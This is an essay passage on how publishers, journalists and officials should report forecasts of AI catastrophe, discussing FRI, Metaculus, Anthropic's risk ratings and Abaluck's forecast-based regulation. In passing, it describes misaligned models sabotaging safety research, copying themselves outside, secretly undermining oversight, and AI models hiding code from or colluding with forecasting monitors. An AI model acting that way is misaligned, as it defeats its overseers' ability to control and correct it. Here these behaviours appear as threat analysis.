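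If the publisher chooses 0.22 percent and the real risk is 5 percent, a government may reject precautions that would have been well worth the money. Choosing 5.1 percent when the real risk is 0.2 percent may lead the government to waste money or hold back a useful technology, and the publisher can't determine which mistake is worse from statistics alone.

The publisher can still be honest about the choice by stating which rule produced the number and what the number is for. Publishing all three numbers would leave more of the choice to the reader, as Jeffrey wanted, but a journalist with room for only one would probably use the first.

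### Shading the number

Worry about misuse can tempt a forecaster to change the estimate itself. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 0.5 percent but publishes 5 percent, because governments ignore anything smaller. Readers can't see what forecasters privately believe. If half of the forecasters who publish 5 percent believe it and the other half believe 0.5 percent, a well-informed reader should treat a published 5 percent as

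0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 2.75%

An honest forecaster's warning of a 5 percent risk then loses almost half its force, which gives that forecaster a reason to exaggerate too.

Deliberately lowering an estimate does the same damage. Officials in L'Aquila intended their "media operation" to make people behave well, by staying calm and no longer listening to an amateur. Vittorini said afterwards that he felt "betrayed by science". People who learn that officials exaggerate safety have good reason to doubt them the next time, even if the officials are telling the truth.

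Douglas gives values an indirect role in science, in deciding how much evidence to require when mistakes have consequences. She agrees with Hempel that a value judgment is never evidence for a claim, so her view doesn't justify shading a probability estimate to influence a decision. A government's duty to act, for example, doesn't make a disaster any more likely. A forecaster who is especially afraid of understating a risk can look for more evidence, or publish a cautious upper limit and label it as one.

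Changing how an estimate is presented is different because the forecaster still reports the same belief. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 can also be stated as a 1 in 263 chance, a 99.62 percent chance of avoiding it, or about 30 million expected deaths. All four are accurate, but they would probably leave readers with quite different impressions. An accurate presentation can still mislead, as the Reactor Safety Study's comparison with meteors did.

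A forecaster can check a change by asking whether explaining it to the audience would spoil its effect. The forecaster could safely explain, "I wrote 1 in 263 because many people read 0.38 percent as zero," but not, "I added four points so that you would do something." By this standard, a forecaster cannot honestly change the estimate but can still say plainly which event it covers and correct an official who misquotes it. The premise that no weightier duty conflicts with acting is therefore true of the easy steps that the L'Aquila scientists could have taken.

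### Forecasts that change what they predict

What people are told about an earthquake can affect how many of them die, but not whether it happens. In L'Aquila, reassurance kept some people indoors and made the earthquake deadlier. For disasters that people cause, a forecast can also affect whether the disaster happens.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 3 percent chance of a major accident, which a safety program would cut to 1 percent. The government will pay for the program only if the published risk is at least 2 percent. A forecaster who expects the government to pay publishes 1 percent, so the government doesn't pay and the risk stays at 3 percent. If the forecaster publishes 3 percent, the government pays and the risk falls to 1 percent. No single published figure can be right, because the risk will be 3 percent if the figure is below 2 percent and 1 percent otherwise.

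An accurate figure can exist if people respond more gradually. Suppose the risk is 4 percent if nobody takes precautions and 1 percent if everybody does, and the share of people who take them rises steadily from none at a published risk of zero to everyone at 4 percent. Then

actual risk = 4% − 0.75 × published risk

| Published risk | People who take precautions | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 10% | 3.7% |
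| 1% | 25% | 3.25% |
| 2.29% | 57% | 2.29% |
| 4% | 100% | 1% |

Publishing 0.4 percent leaves a risk more than nine times as high as the forecast. Only a forecast of 2.29 percent matches the risk that results from publishing it, although publishing 4 percent would make everyone safer. The forecaster can get the benefit of the higher number without exaggerating the risk by publishing two conditional forecasts that stay accurate whatever people decide: 4 percent if nobody takes precautions, and 1 percent if everybody does.

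Nobody knows how strongly forecasts of AI catastrophe affect precautions, or whether a higher figure always leads to more of them. Where warnings do work, the forecaster's record will be a poor measure of how useful they were. In the example, someone who warns of a 4 percent risk and persuades everybody to take precautions has a 99 percent chance of seeing no accident, and may then be told that there was never anything to worry about.

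## What publishers of AI risk forecasts should do

Many of the failures described so far had a cheap remedy that somebody could have applied before the number reached the public. For organizations that publish forecasts of AI harm, those failures suggest eight duties:

1. Define the event in the same sentence as the number. Jim Lehrer's viewers heard that a "serious" reactor accident was about as likely as a meteor hitting a city, but the estimate covered only accidents that quickly kill 1,000 people.
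2. Show how far apart the answers were, how many were zero and which rule combined them. Behind the superforecasters' 0.38 percent were nonzero answers that differed by a factor of 100 billion.
3. Give conditional figures. LEAP's 1 percent for 2050 applies only if AI progress is slow.
4. Put the forecasters' track record beside the forecast, and say what kinds of questions it covers. People have trusted superforecasters on extinction because of a record built mostly on short-term questions.
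5. Date the forecast and retire it when it is stale. The 0.3 percent estimate of epidemic risk relied on outdated views of what AI could do.
6. Disclose who paid and who else has a stake. Fannie Mae commissioned the study that its chief executive later offered to senators as a source of comfort.
7. Say which decisions the number cannot support. Supporters of nuclear power used the Reactor Safety Study in policy disputes, although the man who ran it did not present it as useful for policy.
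8. Correct prominent misuse in public. At the L'Aquila meeting nobody objected to the idea that small tremors were a good sign.

One sentence can include several of these, as in "On September 10, 2026, the median forecast of four AI models was a 0.47 percent chance that AI will directly cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030." A reporter can shorten that sentence only by deliberately cutting the definition.

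Publishers still need to show the spread of estimates when they survey more experts. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that the errors seem to be very fat-tailed. The average of such numbers may never settle down, however many a publisher collects, because one extreme answer can always move it.

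When publishing a forecast, a publisher can name a date or an event after which it will be out of date. Old forecasts stay online, so the page also needs a notice at the top saying the forecast is out of date. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to attach its critical review to copies of the Reactor Safety Study, but a publisher can easily add a notice to a web page.

### The Forecasting Research Institute

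The Forecasting Research Institute already does much of this. In the post that launched AIRO, its dashboard of AI models' forecasts, it defined a catastrophe, dated the forecasts, named the pooling rule and gave the highest and lowest of the four models' answers for 2050. It also set the experts' lower figures beside the models', which makes it harder to present either set as the only estimate.

The track record needs more explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute relies on ForecastBench, where AI has probably caught up with superforecasters. When it announced that result, the institute acknowledged that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It put these caveats near the end of the post, and Good Judgment complained that it had also buried them in a thread on X. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters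 for fall 2026.

Another limit is that ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and gives entrants the market price along with the question. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, counted 527 entrants by August 11. Among those with enough graded market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none clearly did better. Good Judgment notes that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, which is close to copying. An AI model that forecasts a catastrophe in 2050 has no comparable price to copy. A fair note beside AIRO's 0.47 percent would therefore state that AI forecasts well on short-term questions, often when given a market price, and has no track record on catastrophes.

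LEAP, the institute's expert panel, has similar strengths. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to replace bold claims about AI with precise forecasts that can turn out wrong. Co-author Arvind Narayanan thinks probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable for policy. For the survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published the dates, the event and separate figures for slow and rapid progress. But the text of its highlights gives only medians for the catastrophe questions. A median of 5 percent could mean that most experts answered close to 5 percent, or that only a few did and the rest were split evenly between almost zero and 20 percent.

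The institute has also corrected itself in public. One LEAP question asked experts to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the closest match to reality. The institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. In November 2025 readers pointed out that the two differ, since someone can be 99 percent sure that 30 percent of the panel will choose the slow scenario. The institute changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

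Funding information is available, but not always where readers will see it. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a recommended grant of $1,071,000 over two years, under a program on potential risks from advanced AI. The panel's medians are fairly low, which gives little reason to think the grant led it to exaggerate the risks, but readers can judge that only if they know about the grant. AIRO's project page lists no funder. AIRO also has an unusual conflict of interest, because all four of its forecasters are products of OpenAI and Anthropic, and their forecasts could affect how governments regulate both companies.

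### Metaculus

Metaculus states what would count as a yes under each question, shows how the forecast has changed over time and publishes the site's calibration on past questions. It also runs contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the results of four of these contests, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, each with a 95 percent confidence interval. The bots trailed by about 9 to 20 points, though in one quarter the interval included zero, so the difference could have been due to chance. This is a good way to show a track record because readers can see both the result and how uncertain it is.

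None of this measures how accurate the site is about human extinction. Visitors could easily assume that a good calibration chart applies to a question about the year 2100 as well as to one about next month's inflation. A short warning beside the extinction forecast, with a link to the site's questions about near-extinction, would prevent that mistake.

### What "low" means at Anthropic

AI companies also rate the risks of their own models, and Anthropic does so in words. On November 9, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer restrictions for approved organizations. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) as low. The rating had changed during the year.

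| 2026 | Subject | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| April | Company risk assessment | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| September | Opus 5.5 | Low |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Some of Anthropic's practice is very good. In April, it defined the threat next to the rating: AI that powerful organizations use heavily might take advantage of its access to influence decisions, exploit security flaws or make later disasters more likely. For Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) published a dated list of corrections, one of which changed "low" in the summary to "very low" to match the full text. When the rating rose in August, Anthropic explained that it was more uncertain after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company was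 also less confident in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* gives a rating of "low" without defining the word. It supports the rating with a chain of claims that use terms such as "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reading of the 186-page report, explains how these claims fit together. Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could do catastrophic harm, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. It distinguishes misalignment that people have already seen from two kinds that might be hidden, and treats each risk as the product of three factors, which are roughly how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and whether safeguards would fail to stop it.

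Probability words such as "low" are harder to multiply than numbers. If a forecast describes two of its factors as "low", a reader who takes that to mean 1 percent multiplies them to get 1 in 10,000, while a reader who takes it to mean 10 percent gets 1 in 100. Their results differ by a factor of 100 even though both accept the forecast's wording.

The factors also depend on each other. According to the outside reading, the most important claim is that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight secretly. Many of the other claims rely on the absence of observed misbehavior as evidence of safety, which is valid only if the models could not have hidden it. If that claim is wrong, several of the ratings are wrong together, as when one storm jams the dam's gate and washes out the crew's road. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations. It also includes Claude's review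 of the assessment, but Claude is not an independent reviewer because it belongs to the model family being assessed.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was still low, but called such ratings "a function of vibes" and wanted to know what test result would have triggered the next threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is clearer. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the company checks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Mowshowitz reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times at Anthropic, and possibly as much as 3. He disagreed with the decision not to rate this risk at the higher level. The 1.9 figure is below the threshold, but the range extends well above it, so a publisher who reports only the single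 figure leaves out the possibility that the threshold has been crossed.

In its contribution to the Mythos 5.2 release, METR (2026) discloses that nobody paid it, that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it, and that its observations dated from September 23. It also directs readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information. Anthropic could make its own "low" rating as clear as these disclosures by stating the range of probabilities it covers, over what period, and which findings would change it.

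### Letters from a statistics regulator

Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, part of the UK Statistics Authority, which is independent of ministers, corrects misuse of official figures. Anyone can complain to it about a figure. Its staff compare the claim with the published data and ask the department involved for an explanation. If the claim is misleading, the regulator or the authority's chair may write to the person responsible and publish the letter. They cannot fine anyone or force a retraction.

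In September 2017 Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, wrote in a newspaper that Britain would regain control of roughly £350 million a week after leaving the European Union. Within days David Norgrove, chair of the UK Statistics Authority, published a letter calling this "a clear misuse of official statistics", because it confused Britain's gross contribution with its net one. Johnson rejected the criticism and later said the figure had been too low, but the letter gave journalists covering the claim a neutral ruling to cite.

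The same approach works for alarming figures. In November 2020 the regulator criticized the British government for a lack of transparency about the data and assumptions behind projections it had used to justify a lockdown.

Private forecasts of AI harm have no such regulator, but publishers could adopt the procedure. They could accept complaints, write to officials or companies that misuse a forecast, and post the letters. A small office shared by several publishers would be more independent than one run by a single publisher to handle complaints about its own forecasts. An EPA official made a similar request in the 1970s, when he urged the nuclear commission to quickly document misuse of its study.

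### How climate scientists report the extremes

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has had to decide how to report outcomes that are improbable, very harmful and poorly understood. Its authors first assign a level of confidence based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. If they can estimate a likelihood, they use terms with published definitions, such as "very unlikely" for a probability of at most 10 percent. If a dangerous outcome is too poorly understood for them to estimate its likelihood, they can describe how it might happen without giving a probability.

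The panel's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change projects that seas will rise by 0.63 to 1.01 meters by 2100 if greenhouse gas emissions are very high. The panel calls this range "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66 percent. It adds, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 meters cannot be ruled out, because scientists do not understand well how quickly the ice sheets could break up. The chart of the main projection shows this case as a separate dashed line.

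The warning that extreme sea level rise "cannot be ruled out" is more useful than many such warnings because it includes a height, a date, an emissions scenario and a cause. An engineer can build a sea wall for a one-meter rise and make the foundations strong enough for a taller wall. AI forecasters could similarly publish their median alongside a detailed account of a much worse case, including what would have to happen first and what people would notice along the way. They know less about such a case than physicists know about ice, so they would need to be especially clear that the account is not a prediction.

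### Tying regulation to forecasts

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes giving forecasts legal force. Abaluck argues that rules that apply only once an AI system has shown a dangerous ability may come too late. Instead, a government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting models on secure computers, with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each model would independently estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company's current plans went ahead.

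If the probability passed a set level, the company would have to pause development while people carried out an audit. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. Abaluck would first require the models to perform well against human forecasters, and would supplement them with superforecasters until they did.

Abaluck's example supposes that OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, before June 1, 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The question is whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people anywhere in the world by June 1, 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause. Publishers should define the event and state the condition, and a forecast like this would do both better than almost anything now in public use.

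Abaluck leaves the trigger level open, except to say that a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would demand immediate action. One suggestion is to combine the various risks by taking the largest. That would let a company pass with many moderate risks. If the trigger were 1 percent and a company had five independent risks of 0.9 percent each, the largest would be below the trigger, but the chance of at least one disaster would be

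1 − 0.991⁵ ≈ 4.4%

Under the proposal, a company facing a pause might make its research safer, as intended, or hide its riskiest work. Abaluck would punish concealment with large fines, loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal charges. AI models might also hide code from the forecasting models or collude with them, so he would use forecasting models from different developers and keep companies from knowing which ones. He does not expect these measures to prevent all evasion.

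Human forecasters would have new motives too. Abaluck suggests that companies could run internal prediction markets, in which employees trade with money the company gives them. If an employee owns $2 million in company shares and expects a pause to cut their value by 20 percent, a pause would cost the employee $400,000. The employee might be willing to lose $10,000 of the company's money on trades that lower the forecast risk. A rival's employees would have the opposite motive. These motives are a good reason to treat market prices as one input among several.

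The forecasts would also be difficult to grade. If a forecast of disaster after release stops the release, nobody will learn whether it was right. Most forecasts above the trigger would therefore go ungraded, and a model that raised many false alarms might never be found out. Abaluck proposes testing the models on more frequent events, such as release dates, test scores and smaller security incidents. This would expose incompetent forecasters, but skill on those events might not carry over to disasters.

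Abaluck also points out that a high forecast shows that some action is needed, but not which action is best. To choose, regulators would need to know how much each measure would lower the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about this in its study of epidemics, and forecasters expected two safeguards together to bring the risk almost back to its starting level.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Insurers have practice at estimating losses, and regulators could compare their estimates with the forecasters'. But insurers have less incentive to be accurate in an exercise where they lose no money if they are wrong than when pricing a policy they may have to pay out on.

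### Unread caveats and small teams

Readers may skip caveats, as many did with the Reactor Safety Study, so publishers should put them beside the estimate rather than on a separate page. In the experiments on uncertainty and public trust, people noticed a range when they saw it with the figure. Publishers can also include the definition in the image that people share, and test a draft by asking a few strangers what they think the number means.

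Small teams cannot check every quotation. They can send corrections only to officials, company executives and large news outlets, and rely on readers to report mistakes, as the British regulator does. Ten letters a year at half a day each would take one person a week. Some corrections would draw more attention to a false claim, so a publisher should usually leave an obscure blog post alone.

The people who quote a forecast bear much of the responsibility for quoting it accurately. A publisher who has done all eight things is not to blame when a newspaper leaves out the date. But accurate quotation is much easier when the publisher has written a sentence worth copying.

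### What journalists and officials owe

A journalist who reports a forecast should state the event, the deadline, any condition and whose forecast it is, and check that the headline matches. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) covered a study, apparently Noetel's survey of 272 experts, in which respondents gave a 20 percent chance of AI doing something catastrophic within five years. The headline said that "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities", which implies that the other four think it couldn't. But an expert who gives a catastrophe a 20 percent chance thinks it could happen, so the headline probably made the experts sound less worried than they were.

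Journalists should also look for a second estimate by different people or a different method, and report it if it differs a lot. When an interviewee offers a P(doom), journalists will probably learn more from asking what evidence would change it than from the number itself.

Officials should do all of this and more, because they make decisions for other people. Many will see these forecasts secondhand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, draws on work by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development for its scenarios and forecasts. A minister's staff should read the question the forecasters were asked before putting a figure from such a document in a speech.

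An official who cites a low probability as a reason not to act should say what harm the estimate covers, why the available precautions aren't worth taking, who will monitor the risk, and what would reopen the question. An official who cites a high probability to justify restrictions should explain how much the restrictions would reduce it. If the publisher tells an official that they have misused its forecast, the official should respond publicly and correct what they said.
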